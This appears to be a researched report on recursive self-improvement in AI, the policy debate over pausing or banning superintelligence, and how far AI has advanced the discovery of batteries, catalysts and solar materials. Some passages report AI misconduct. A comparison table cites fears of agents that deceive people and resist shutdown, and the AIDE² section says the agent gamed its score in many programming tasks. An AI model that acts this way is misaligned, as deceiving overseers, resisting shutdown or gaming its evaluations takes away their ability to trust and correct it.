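Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor at the University of California, Santa Cruz, would prevent recursive self-improvement. He calls the fully autonomous form "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity" in *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. He argues that AI works much faster than people, so self-improvement speeds up as AI takes over more of the process. Aguirre is also an advocate on this issue, as head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence.

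John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, says in the same story that researchers have used AI for years to write code for the next generation of AI, and that efforts to make models train new ones have brought minor improvements rather than great leaps. Aguirre thinks the leaps are now much closer. Anthropic had just reported that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, where "leading" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision.

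The case for stopping doesn't depend on Aguirre being right about the timing. A fusion plant that arrives ten years late can still supply power, but people who lose control of a superintelligent AI may never get it back. Bengio and colleagues apply the precautionary principle, under which developers should establish that an experiment is safe before running it if it could cause extreme harm and nobody can estimate how likely that is. Anthropic, which is much closer than they are to building self-improving AI, says the rare misalignment in today's models might compound as they build their successors, becoming more frequent and harder to understand.

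The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. It defines superintelligence as AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement has 71,390 signatures. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also names Steve Bannon among the signatories, and the Center for AI Safety counts five Nobel laureates. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the organisers in which 64% of people agreed with the proposal and 5% supported the status quo.

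A ban on these terms would not affect FORUM-AI, and the Future of Life Institute says that AI tools could help solve humanity's most pressing challenges. The ban would rule out the end point of Socher's plan, a superintelligence that improves itself to theoretical limits. Its effect on the steps towards that point is less clear, because the statement prohibits a level of ability and does not mention self-improvement. A self-improving system that advanced quickly enough could exceed that level before anybody had measured it. The statement also does not specify who would decide whether scientists had reached a consensus.

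Anthropic's proposal from June 2026 is milder. The company asked for the option of an industry-wide pause, and it expects that it would slow down or pause if the other leading developers verifiably did the same. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported this as a call for the pause itself, made just as the company prepared to sell shares to the public.

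A pause would require well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree to stop under the same conditions and to have a way to check on each other. They would also have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Nuclear arms control is the obvious precedent, but those agreements took decades to build, and a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. The computers used for training also have many legitimate uses, and a laboratory that cheated might take the lead.

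The ban would require developers to stop until they can satisfy scientists and the public, while Anthropic's proposal would let them continue until they can verify one another's restraint. Anthropic's proposal is easier for a company to support, partly because nobody can yet do that verification, so the company would not yet have to stop.

### What waiting would cost

If self-improving AI could bring cheap clean power sooner, delaying it would also do harm by prolonging some of the problems with today's energy supply. The World Health Organization estimates that smoke from cooking with wood, charcoal and other dirty fuels kills about 3 million people a year. Roughly 700 million people have no electricity, and the world's energy use releases nearly 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

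How much is harder to say. A rough estimate of the cost is

cost of delay = d × f × s × H

where d is the number of years by which people hold back the AI, f is the fraction of that delay that reaches the users of new energy technology, s is the share of the harm the technology would prevent, and H is the harm per year. Take H as the 3 million deaths from smoke and, to invent the other numbers, let d be one year, f a half and s a tenth. The delay would cost 150,000 lives.

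That is a terrible loss of life, but it is about 0.002% of the world's population. Counting only deaths, a year's delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.002 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change in risk. s may also be lower than a tenth, because electric cookers and solar panels already exist and many families without them are too poor to buy them. However, a general system might also speed up medicine, which would make waiting more harmful.

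If limited systems such as FORUM-AI or a Scientist AI could deliver most of the energy technology that self-improving AI could, then delaying self-improving AI would postpone only the extra benefit it offers. People who want to stop recursive self-improvement therefore have good reason to hope that limited systems work.

Waiting may not reduce the risk at all. Anthropic says a single laboratory could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which laboratory leads. If the new leader were less careful, the pause might make a catastrophe more likely. Governments also feel pressure to stay ahead. According to CSIS, the Trump administration presents the Genesis Mission as this generation's Manhattan Project and wants it to restore American technological leadership over China.

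This is a strong argument against one developer pausing while others continue, but companies can misuse it. It depends on the leading developer being safer than the one behind, and any developer can believe it is safer than its rivals. It is also not a reason to oppose a pause that everyone could verify.

### How the positions compare

Only the prohibition statement and Anthropic's proposal include explicit conditions for changing course. The other entries in the last column are inferences from each side's argument.

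| Position | Would build | Expects | Fears | Question that could change its mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socher (Recursive) | A self-improving AI researcher, later used for other sciences | A century of breakthroughs in a decade | Sciences too specialised for people to cover | Does skill at AI research carry over to matter? |
| Pandey (Periodic Labs) | AI that learns from physical experiments | Better superconductors, then more computing power | Shortages of chips and electricity | Can software keep improving on a fixed stock of chips? |
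| Suleyman | Expert systems for particular fields, with limited autonomy | Cheap clean power and storage before 2040 | AI that nobody can contain | Can anyone keep a self-improving system contained? |
| Genesis Mission | A shared AI platform for science | Twice the research productivity within a decade | Loss of US leadership to China | Does research output rise measurably? |
| Bengio and colleagues | A predictor without goals that proposes experiments | Faster science without agents | Agents that deceive people and resist shutdown | Can anyone show that a superintelligent agent is safe? |
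| Future of Life Institute | AI tools, but no superintelligence for now | Major benefits from tools alone | Loss of control, possibly extinction | Do scientists agree it is safe, and does the public want it? |
| Anthropic | Frontier AI, with the option of a verified pause | Research skills that transfer to other sciences | Misalignment that compounds across generations | Can rivals verify that they have all stopped? |

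## Does skill at AI research carry over to physics and chemistry?

Socher's plan to build a self-improving AI researcher first and apply it to energy later works only if skill at improving AI also helps improve materials. AI companies have published a good deal about how well their models now do AI research. There is much less evidence on whether this skill transfers to other sciences, and nearly all of it comes from problems that a computer can score.

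### How far AI improves AI

Anthropic has released the most detailed figures. It gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure doesn't mean real training would speed up by that much, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. The comparison between models is more informative than the figure itself.

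In that test, people set the goal and the measure of success. To see whether its models could choose a direction, Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in early 2026 when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. This judge preferred the model's suggestion 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview.

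In all of these cases, Anthropic already knew the person could have done better. In 127 other cases, where the person's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Anthropic ran this second comparison to check for bias, and the low figure suggests the judge doesn't simply favour Claude. It also suggests the models are much better at spotting a poor direction than at improving on a good one.

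Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it, using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly from the small models they studied to production-scale ones, which makes it hard to be confident that success with language models would carry over to electrolytes.

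OpenAI measures how often its agents finish research tasks without help. In October, they completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' skill evidently varies even within AI research, with success rates ranging from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

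*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development. In September, the company had cautioned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with such measures. An agent that finishes more tasks may be finishing the easier ones, or leaving more for someone else to check.

According to The News International, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credits using AI to help build new models for both the company's recent gains and its faster release schedule. The schedule is weak evidence of faster progress, because a company can release models more often without improving them faster.

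### Evidence that the skill transfers

Anthropic expects that systems capable of automating AI research would have skills that transfer to the rest of science and could begin to revolutionise other fields. The company's data cover coding and AI experiments, so they do not test this forecast.

There are still reasons to think the skill carries over. A lot of work in physics and chemistry now consists of writing simulations, cleaning data and fitting models, and an agent that can find out why a training run crashed can probably find out why a simulation did. Anthropic also argues that AI advances mostly through researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again, and seldom through flashes of insight. Much battery research works the same way.

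The most direct test of transfer comes from Weco AI, a company that builds research agents. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called AIDE². In its inner loop, an agent works on AI research tasks within a fixed budget, and in its outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if it does better on data that the inner agent never sees. Over eight days, the system kept seven of the outer agent's 99 rewrites, which raised the inner agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

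Srikanth and colleagues then asked the rewritten agents to improve the core of a physics-based weather-forecasting model, a problem unlike any used to select them. The agents found the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all three attempts. The original agent and the human-engineered one each reached a comparable solution at most once.

An agent that had improved at AI research also became better at optimising a physics simulation. The evidence comes from three attempts at one weather task, and the agents could score each change on a computer without waiting for new weather observations. The version from step 47 did slightly better on this task than the final version from step 85, so the last two rewrites improved the agent's grade on AI tasks without helping it further with physics.

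An agent that optimises a score can also learn to game it. On a separate set of programming tasks, the share of cases in which the agent gamed the score fell from 55% to 32% over the run, although nobody had selected for this. The human-engineered agent's share was 39%. A programmer can often expose such cheating by running the program on new inputs, but a battery researcher might have to build and test another batch of cells.

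### Why mathematics and code moved first

*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) points out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can check a candidate solution at almost no cost, often as soon as the AI produces it. Systems that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have therefore improved results on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, as with most energy materials, each test is slow and expensive and settles only part of the question.

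A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts from an OpenAI model, many of them with proofs formalised in Lean. No equivalent program can read the recipe for a solid electrolyte and confirm that the material will last ten years in a car.

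Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. The number of experiments that can follow one another in a year is

sequential trials per year = 8,760 hours ÷ hours per trial

Recursive's system trained each candidate in its NanoChat test for five minutes, so one computer can run about 105,000 trials a year, each building on the last. Testing whether a battery survives 1,000 charging cycles of two hours each takes 2,000 hours, or about 83 days, so a laboratory can complete only four such tests in a row in a year. Each software trial is 24,000 times as fast. Two hours is already fast for a charging cycle, and at ten hours a cycle the battery test would take more than a year.

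Testing many cells at once helps laboratories a great deal but doesn't remove the difference. Suppose, as an invented example, that one trial in a thousand improves on the best design so far. The software loop would find about 105 improvements a year and could build each one on the last. A laboratory that tested 1,000 cells in every round would have a 63% chance of finding at least one improvement per round, so it could expect to advance between two and three times a year. If two cells in the same round were better, the laboratory might be able to combine them, but it couldn't have used the results from one to design the other.

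A shorter test is the obvious solution. In 2019, Severson and colleagues trained a model on 124 commercial lithium-ion cells and predicted cell life from the first 100 cycles, with an average error of about 9%. At two hours a cycle, 100 cycles take just over eight days, which would allow 43 rounds a year instead of four. But those cells all had the same chemistry, and a new electrolyte may fail in a way that was absent from the training data. Only the long test would then reveal the failure.

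Slow tests also make it harder to train the AI. Reinforcement learning needs many graded answers, and Zitnik and colleagues describe the feedback from biomedical tests as sparse, delayed and noisy. A research agent for batteries would get the quickest feedback on properties such as conductivity, which a laboratory can measure within hours of pressing a pellet. Its work on conductivity would probably improve first and its work on battery lifetime much later, even though buyers care about both.

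### Self-improving agents in science

Several groups have already tried to combine self-improvement with scientific research. The attempt closest to materials is MIRA, a research agent from the Chinese company Deep Principle. According to *40项实验全面SOTA，超级递归智能体自主打造最强材料基座模型* (2026), an article on the business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) that draws on the company's own report, MIRA built MPA, a model that predicts measured properties of molecules, such as boiling point, toxicity and solubility.

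Over a month, MIRA ran more than 100 rounds of proposing a change, testing it and deciding what to do next. People asked the opening question, confirmed the direction and reviewed the work at certain stages. MIRA first added data from chemical calculations and the literature. When extra data began to help less, it turned to the model's structure. It found that some properties grow with the size of a molecule while others do not, and added a part that sums the contributions of individual atoms. The finished model's error on heat of combustion was 51% lower than that of a version given only the first stage of training.

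The article gives the average improvement as 10%, 14.0% and 14.6% in different places, and only the 14.0% has a clear baseline, the version with first-stage training alone. By any of these figures, MIRA produced a better chemical model, which is modest support for transfer. But the task was mostly machine learning, and MIRA could score each round against measurements that chemists had already made, without having to synthesize anything. The new model also didn't become part of MIRA, so there is no sign that MIRA got better at research.

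*DiscoveryRSI* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tries to improve the research agent itself. Teams of agents propose and revise scientific hypotheses, mostly in medicine and biology. The system credits the steps that led to good hypotheses, trains the model on them, and separately edits its harness (the instructions, tools and code around the model). It then starts again with new questions.

After two rounds, the average quality of its hypotheses had risen from 4.86 to 5.39, according to an AI judge. The first round added 0.32 points and the second 0.21. Most of the gain came from better plans for testing the hypotheses, while the scores for importance and novelty both fell. The agents also became less likely to abandon a line of thought for a new question, doing so in 5.0% of episodes after training, compared with 21.7% before. That may be sensible for a clinical study in which the data already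 exist, but it could make the agents worse at finding a new class of electrolyte.

Zhong and colleagues also tried the system on batteries. It produced 351 hypotheses on topics such as how cells degrade and how past use affects ageing. AI reviewers gave those with complete scores an average of 5.61, which is hard to interpret without the untrained model's score on the same questions. Nobody tested the hypotheses in a laboratory, which Zhong and colleagues call a necessary next step.

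The biggest jump in scores comes from *ScienceBuddy* (Xue, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a research assistant that learns from its conversations with scientists. The researchers started with a small open model and put it through three cycles, each with ten attempts to improve the harness followed by twenty training updates to the model. Its accuracy on biomedical test questions rose from 42.2% to 73.3%. By the end, it correctly answered a third of all the questions that it had missed at the start, and missed only 2.2% that it had originally got right.

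A separate and much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, diagnosed the weaker system's mistakes and wrote the changes to its harness. Astra itself stayed the same throughout. Xue and colleagues say that better task performance does not imply a stronger improvement mechanism. The questions also had known answers, since they covered reading papers, searching databases, fixing laboratory protocols and assessing genes.

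*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from Huawei, goes furthest in letting an agent change its own methods. The agent worked on 21 problems in areas such as algorithm design and geometry, with up to 100 attempts at each. It could rewrite how it chose which solutions to develop, how it remembered past attempts and how it diagnosed its own failures. It made between 2 and 22 revisions per problem, with a median of 11. In one run, it discovered that a rule it was using kept the five weakest solutions and threw away better ones. After it fixed the rule, the winning solution descended from one it had previously discarded.

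On ten programming-contest problems, Organon scored 20.5% higher on average than the next best search method, though it scored lower than rival methods on both geometry problems. Ahmed and colleagues also report that on 14 of the 21 problems, at least 70% of the total improvement came after the agent's first revision, but the agent typically made that revision after only four attempts, so most of the improvement would probably have come later anyway. All 21 problems were computational, although the paper presents Organon as an agent for scientific discovery. The agent also started afresh on each problem, so it couldn't apply what it had learned about doing research on one problem to the next.

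### Did anything get better at improving?

The acceleration that Socher hopes for would require a system that gets better at improving itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 114 studies of self-improving AI to see how often researchers test for this. Ninety of the studies describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement.

Only 60% of those 90 studies test the final system on tasks that played no part in choosing the improvements. Without such a test, random error in the scores can look like improvement. If a system tries 100 equally good versions of itself and random error shifts each score by about one point, the best-scoring version will appear about 2.5 points better than average, but this gain will vanish on a new test. MIRA's error figures may have this problem, because they come from the benchmark whose results seem to have guided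 its choices. Only 22% of the studies evaluate two or more full reruns of the loop.

Chen and colleagues recommend a "swap test" for claims that the improver itself got better. Researchers give an early and a later version of the improver the same starting system and the same budget. If the later version produces a better successor, it is the better improver. Without the common starting point, a later improver may look good because it inherited a better system, or look bad because the easy improvements have already been made. Of the 26 studies that claim a better improver, 23 make some related comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later version under these conditions.

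The five systems described here fare as follows.

| System | What improved | Rounds | Did the improver get better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | 99 proposed rewrites, 7 kept | Unclear: a rewritten agent worked as the improver, but not measurably better than the human-engineered one |
| MIRA | A separate model of molecular properties | More than 100 | No sign of it |
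| DiscoveryRSI | A model that writes hypotheses, and its harness | 2 | Not shown; the second round added less than the first |
| ScienceBuddy | A small model and its harness | 3 | No, the improver was fixed |
| Organon | Solutions to 21 problems, and the agent's own search methods | 2 to 22 revisions per problem | Possibly within a problem, but without a controlled test |

AIDE² comes closest to an answer. Srikanth and colleagues put one of the rewritten agents in charge of the outer loop, and it continued to find improvements. They could not tell whether it ran the loop better than the human-engineered agent, because the results were too noisy and more runs would have cost too much. Three runs of the original experiment produced seven, four and two accepted rewrites, which gives some idea of how much luck is involved.

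A swap test that used real batteries would be far slower. If judging each successor took five rounds of 1,000-cycle tests, at 83 days a round, the comparison would last almost 14 months, even if the laboratory tested both successors side by side. A materials system that had to learn from lifetime tests could therefore run for years before anyone knew whether its improvement was compounding.

Socher's plan avoids this delay because the system would improve on fast software tasks and move to materials later. But its developers would then need to know whether each gain in AI research also made it better at chemistry, and the weather result from AIDE² suggests that it might not. They could test this by giving successive versions of the system the same materials problem, with the same number of physical samples, and checking whether later versions found better materials. None of the five systems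 has been tested this way.

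## What AI has found so far in materials, batteries and solar cells

For years, researchers have used AI that doesn't improve itself to look for energy materials. The simplest way to judge the results is to count how many materials each project predicted, how many were made, how many worked in a device and how many are on sale. The numbers usually fall sharply from one stage to the next.

### GNoME's list of crystals

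In November 2023, Google DeepMind published the results of GNoME, a neural network that estimates how stable a crystal would be. In each round, the network picked out the most promising candidate crystals, slower quantum-mechanical calculations checked them, and the network trained on the results. According to *Energy-GNoME* (2024), a later project that uses computers to screen GNoME's list for materials with energy uses, this process found more than 2.2 million structures. Only about 380,000 of them still look stable when their stability is compared with that of the others.

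Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two materials chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, then went through part of the list in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*. They looked for compounds that were credible, new and useful, and found "scant evidence" of any that were all three. They picked ten entries at random and matched every one to a structure already on record. Another 18,138 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements that do not occur in usable quantities in nature.

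The list also includes a compound of terbium, samarium, selenium and oxygen in which the terbium and samarium occupy separate sites in the crystal. The two ions have the same charge and are nearly the same size, so in a furnace they would almost certainly mix at random, and chemists would get a disordered version of a known structure instead of the ordered compound.

The calculations miss this because they describe a crystal at absolute zero and ignore entropy. When equal amounts of two elements mix at random over a set of sites, the crystal's free energy falls by

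k × T × ln 2

for each atom on those sites, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. That is about 0.018 electronvolts at room temperature and 0.076 at 1,000°C. The ordered version wins only if scrambling the atoms costs more than this.

*Autonomous discovery of new structure-plausibility laws for explainable and rapid crystal diagnosis* (2026) calculated the energy needed to disrupt the atomic order in 23 GNoME crystals. The median was 0.0001 electronvolts per atom, compared with 0.036 for ten crystals that chemists had made. In 18 of the 23, the predicted order would not survive at room temperature. However, all 23 came from entries that had failed one of the study's plausibility rules, so the share for the whole GNoME list may be lower.

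DeepMind stands by all its claims, according to Silicon Republic, but later work on disorder mostly supports the chemists. *AI-Driven Expansion and Application of the Alexandria Database* (2025) used a model that predicts disorder from a compound's formula, and estimated that 80% to 84% of GNoME's crystals would be disordered. Most of GNoME's crystals contain four or five elements, which makes disorder more likely. For three-element compounds alone, the estimate was 59% to 65% in GNoME and 35% to 39% in Alexandria, a rival database whose own team made the comparison.

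DeepMind counted 736 GNoME structures that other laboratories had made independently. This is good evidence that some of the predictions are right, but those chemists hadn't needed GNoME. *Bridging Theory and Experiment in Materials Discovery* (2025) compared the list with the main database of known crystals and found seventeen structures that chemists had recently made.

### The A-Lab and what counts as new

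The A-Lab, the robotic powder laboratory that FORUM-AI now uses, tried to make predicted compounds without human help. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (2023) that it made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. When a recipe failed, the software could try another.

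Other chemists soon objected. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the diffraction data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. They thought that about two thirds were probably known, disordered versions of the intended compounds, and that earlier papers had reported most of the rest.

In an *Author Correction* published in *Nature* in January 2026, the A-Lab team explains that by "new" it had meant new to its prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. The team reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 successes and found the other four inconclusive. It also removed a compound that it had included in the training data by mistake. The total is now 36 successes out of 57 targets. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* that this total still includes partly disordered versions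 of targets as successes.

The corrected result is decent evidence that robots can make powders, at a rate of about two target compounds a day, but much weaker evidence that AI can find new materials. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), the materials scientist Basita Das says a chemist can produce perhaps one or two materials in five years. That rate is not directly comparable with the robots' rate, because Das counts a discovery only when someone has conceived a material, worked out how to make it, made it and validated it. The A-Lab's newer software flags unclear diffraction patterns for a human expert.

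### How often the predictions come true

Di Gianluca and colleagues at the University of Florida ran a stricter test. They used an electric arc to melt together the ingredients of 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly stable, then checked what formed. They counted a compound as a success only if the predicted ordered structure appeared and nobody had reported the compound before.

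Three compounds clearly passed, but all three contain platinum, which would make them expensive to use in quantity. A fourth, YAl3Cu2, mostly had the predicted order, but chemists already knew of the same type of structure with a different ratio of yttrium, aluminium and copper. Two others formed as predicted but had already been reported in older papers. Ten became disordered relatives of the target, and most of the rest separated into other compounds or gave patterns that the researchers could not identify.

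A separate model that estimates the chance of disorder from the formula alone would have filtered out many of the failures. Its estimate was above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and about 20% for the three clear successes.

Some of the other compounds might form by a slower method than arc melting. The success rate also depends heavily on which kinds of compounds researchers try to make. In earlier work that the Florida group describes, Gautier and colleagues made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in a chemical family that chemists understand well. Narayan and colleagues made none of the 15 predicted sulfides and selenides they tried.

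MatterGen, which Microsoft published in *Nature* in January 2025, has had the same problem. It is a generative model, so it produces new crystal structures with requested properties instead of screening a list. Microsoft requested a material with a bulk modulus, a measure of resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. Chemists made one of the model's suggestions, TaCr2O6, and measured 169 gigapascals. This is fairly close, which suggests that the model can design for a chosen property. But tantalum and chromium shared sites in the sample's crystal structure, and according to Di Gianluca and colleagues, chemists had already made this disordered form in 1971.

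*Substitution-Based Analysis of Structural Novelty for Generative Models of Materials* (2026) examined the output of generative models, including MatterGen. Between 81% and 92% of the samples were copies of training structures or structures that a chemist could reach by swapping elements in one. Reinforcement learning reduced the copies but did not increase the share of structures that were neither. Swapping elements can lead to useful materials, such as the electrolyte Li6PS5Cl, but chemists can do it without a generative model.

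### Microsoft's electrolyte search

In 2024, Microsoft and Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built a working battery using a solid electrolyte they had identified by prediction. *Breaking Bottlenecks in Solid Electrolyte Discovery with Large Artificial Intelligence Models* (2026) reports that they started with more than 32 million candidates and predicted that about half a million might be stable. They then filtered for properties such as how quickly lithium moves through the crystal, how soft it is and what it costs. Science News' *Artificial intelligence helped scientists create a new type of battery* reports that 23 promising options remained, and that the team made and tested one of them.

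Most of the speed came from replacing quantum-chemistry calculations with a machine-learning model. Microsoft's Nathan Baker told Utility Dive that this could make a simulation up to half a million times faster. It did not speed up the laboratory work, and some of the results there were disappointing. The supplement to *Accelerating computational materials discovery with artificial intelligence and cloud high-performance computing* (2024) describes screening experiments that produced mainly Li3YCl6, a known compound, and unreacted lithium chloride. Chemists would expect such a mixture if one of the candidates, Li5YCl8, had failed to form, because its formula equals one unit of Li3YCl6 plus two of lithium chloride.

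The material that worked replaces some of the lithium with sodium, and Microsoft said it used up to 70% less lithium than a conventional battery. According to Fast Company Middle East, coin-sized cells powered a digital clock and some LED lights. Running a clock is an easy test for a project that Microsoft's *Unlocking a new era for scientific discovery with AI* (2024) presented as a search for a better battery. A carmaker would want to know how fast the cell charges and how much capacity it retains after 1,000 cycles.

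More than two years later, the 2026 review of solid electrolytes still describes the project as an example of large-scale screening followed by a targeted experiment. It recommends feeding laboratory results back into the models as the next step. No commercial cell is publicly known to use the material.

### How CRESt's closed loop works

Microsoft's search ran in one direction, from a long list of candidates to a sample, while CRESt, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses each result to choose the next experiment. Its first task was to find a catalyst for a fuel cell that makes electricity from formate, a salt. These cells usually rely on palladium and other precious metals. *Accelerating multimetallic catalyst discovery with robotics and agentic AI* (2025) and Winn's *AI system learns from many types of scientific information and runs experiments* (2025) describe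 this process.

1. A researcher tells CRESt in ordinary language what to look for. A recipe can include up to 20 starting ingredients.
2. Language models search scientific papers for what is known about those ingredients and turn each possible recipe into a long string of numbers. A statistical method then compresses the numbers into a few dimensions that keep most of the useful variation.
3. A second statistical model predicts how well each untested recipe would perform and how uncertain that prediction is. It uses both figures to choose the next recipes.
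4. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them very briefly to form metal particles, and measure the particles' structure and electrical performance.
5. Cameras watch the work. If a sample is a millimetre out of shape or a pipette has moved something out of place, a vision model can point this out and suggest a correction.
6. The measurements and the researchers' comments go back into the system, which redraws the map of possible recipes and chooses again.

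The choice in step 3 uses a rule called the knowledge gradient. If μ(n) is the predicted performance of each recipe after n experiments, the value of testing recipe x next is

KG(x) = E[ max μ(n+1) | test x ] − max μ(n)

or how much the best prediction should improve, on average, once the result is in. Suppose that recipe A will certainly score 1.0, while recipe B should score 0.9, give or take a standard deviation of 0.3. Testing A again teaches the system nothing. B probably won't beat A, but it might beat it by a lot, and the expected improvement from an exact test of B is about 0.08. CRESt would therefore test B.

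In three months, CRESt made more than 900 combinations of elements and ran about 3,500 electrochemical tests. The best catalyst contains eight elements: palladium, platinum, copper, gold, iridium, cerium, niobium and chromium. It delivered 9.3 times as much power density per dollar as pure palladium. In a working fuel cell, it set a record for power density with a quarter as much precious metal as earlier devices.

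This is one of the strongest results so far, because the researchers measured performance in a real device. But the 9.3-fold figure includes savings on metal, so it doesn't mean the cell produces 9.3 times as much power. Copper, cerium, niobium and chromium are much cheaper than palladium, but the catalyst also contains platinum, gold and iridium. Formate fuel cells are a small field, and three months of testing cannot show that a catalyst will last for years.

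CRESt also needs people. Poor reproducibility was a big problem early on, and although the cameras helped, the researchers did most of the debugging themselves. Ju Li, who led the work, calls CRESt an assistant to human researchers, not a replacement for them.

### Closed loops for batteries and catalysts

In 2020, before CRESt existed, Attia and colleagues used a closed-loop system to search 224 charging schedules for a way to charge lithium-ion cells in ten minutes without wearing them out. Software predicted each cell's life from its early cycles and used the predictions to choose which schedules to test next. The search took 16 days, while testing every schedule until the cells wore out would have taken more than 500. The researchers varied only the charging schedule, not the materials inside the cells.

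Dave and colleagues reported in 2022 that a system called Clio had taken 42 experiments over two working days to find six promising liquid electrolyte mixtures for fast charging. Small pouch cells charged faster with some of these mixtures than with a standard electrolyte. *NIMO* (2026) describes a larger system built by Japan's National Institute for Materials Science. Its robots mix liquid electrolytes and test up to 96 cells at once, and its software uses the results to choose the next mixtures.

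Liquid electrolytes suit this kind of search because a robot can mix a new recipe in minutes by changing the proportions. Work on solid electrolytes is harder to automate because they have to go through a furnace and a press.

Some of the best-documented gains in speed come from catalyst research. The Trienens Institute's *Northwestern researcher Edward Sargent applies AI to accelerate energy science discovery* (2026) describes a search for a catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into propylene, a raw material for plastics. Robots tested 300 mixtures drawn from 15 elements, and the best one appeared after five rounds. The search was about 165 times as fast as a conventional one. Automation made it about 33 times as fast, and researchers who adjusted the model between rounds made it another five times as fast, so the search would have been slower without them.

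The same group looked for ruthenium oxides that help split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Catalysts for this reaction tend to be active or durable, but not both. The researchers combined theory with measurements to estimate how active a catalyst would be, how long it would last and whether it could be made. After 379 experiments, they had seven oxides with a better balance of activity and stability than earlier catalysts. Because the search considered durability from the start, it was less likely to end with an active material that soon dissolves.

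### Solar cells and language-model agents

Perovskite solar cells need a thin layer that carries positive charge out of the crystal. In 2024, Wu and colleagues reported in *Science* that they had found new molecules for this layer using automated synthesis and Bayesian optimisation, the same general method that CRESt uses. Cells with the best of these molecules converted 26.2% of sunlight into electricity, or 25.9% in a certified measurement. That is an excellent efficiency for a small laboratory cell, but it doesn't show how long the cell will last.

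Other groups use language models to suggest which compounds to try. *From large language models to AI agents in energy materials research* (2025) describes Perovskite-R1, a model trained on 1,232 papers and a library of 33,269 compounds to propose additives that repair defects in perovskite films. The review also describes ChatBattery, a system for battery cathodes. Its developers made three of the materials it helped them find and reported that these stored 18.5% to 28.8% more charge than a widely used commercial cathode. As with the solar cells, the early results are encouraging but provide little evidence of how long the cathodes would last.

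In *Materials research with a general-purpose agent*, Pires, Cavignac and colleagues (2026) instead tried an ordinary commercial coding agent. They connected it to the Alexandria database, several prediction models and a map of 17.4 billion possible chemical reactions, and asked it for a solar-cell material that was cheap, non-toxic, possible to make and new to solar cells.

The agent answered in 4 minutes and 20 seconds. It first chose SrSnS2, which has a suitable band gap, the property that determines which light a material absorbs. It then found that the reaction to make SrSnS2 releases only 0.006 electronvolts per atom, too little to stop the strontium and tin from mixing at furnace temperatures, so it rejected the compound. GNoME's calculations did not include this check. The agent then chose Sr2ZnP2, which chemists had made once, in 2011, and wrote a plan for making it.

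Pires and colleagues later calculated a band gap of 1.50 electronvolts for Sr2ZnP2, reasonably close to the agent's estimate of 1.63, but they did not make the material. With web search alone, the same agent proposed only what was already in the literature, so the data seem to have mattered more than the agent's general ability. Each answer came from a single run.

Their paper warns that standard simulations typically get formation energies wrong by tens of millielectronvolts per atom, about the margin that separates most stable compounds from unstable ones. When the researchers ranked possible recipes by the energy they release, the ranking did worse than chance at picking the ingredients chemists use. The most energetic recipes tend to involve substances that chemists avoid handling in air.

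### Start-ups and national laboratories

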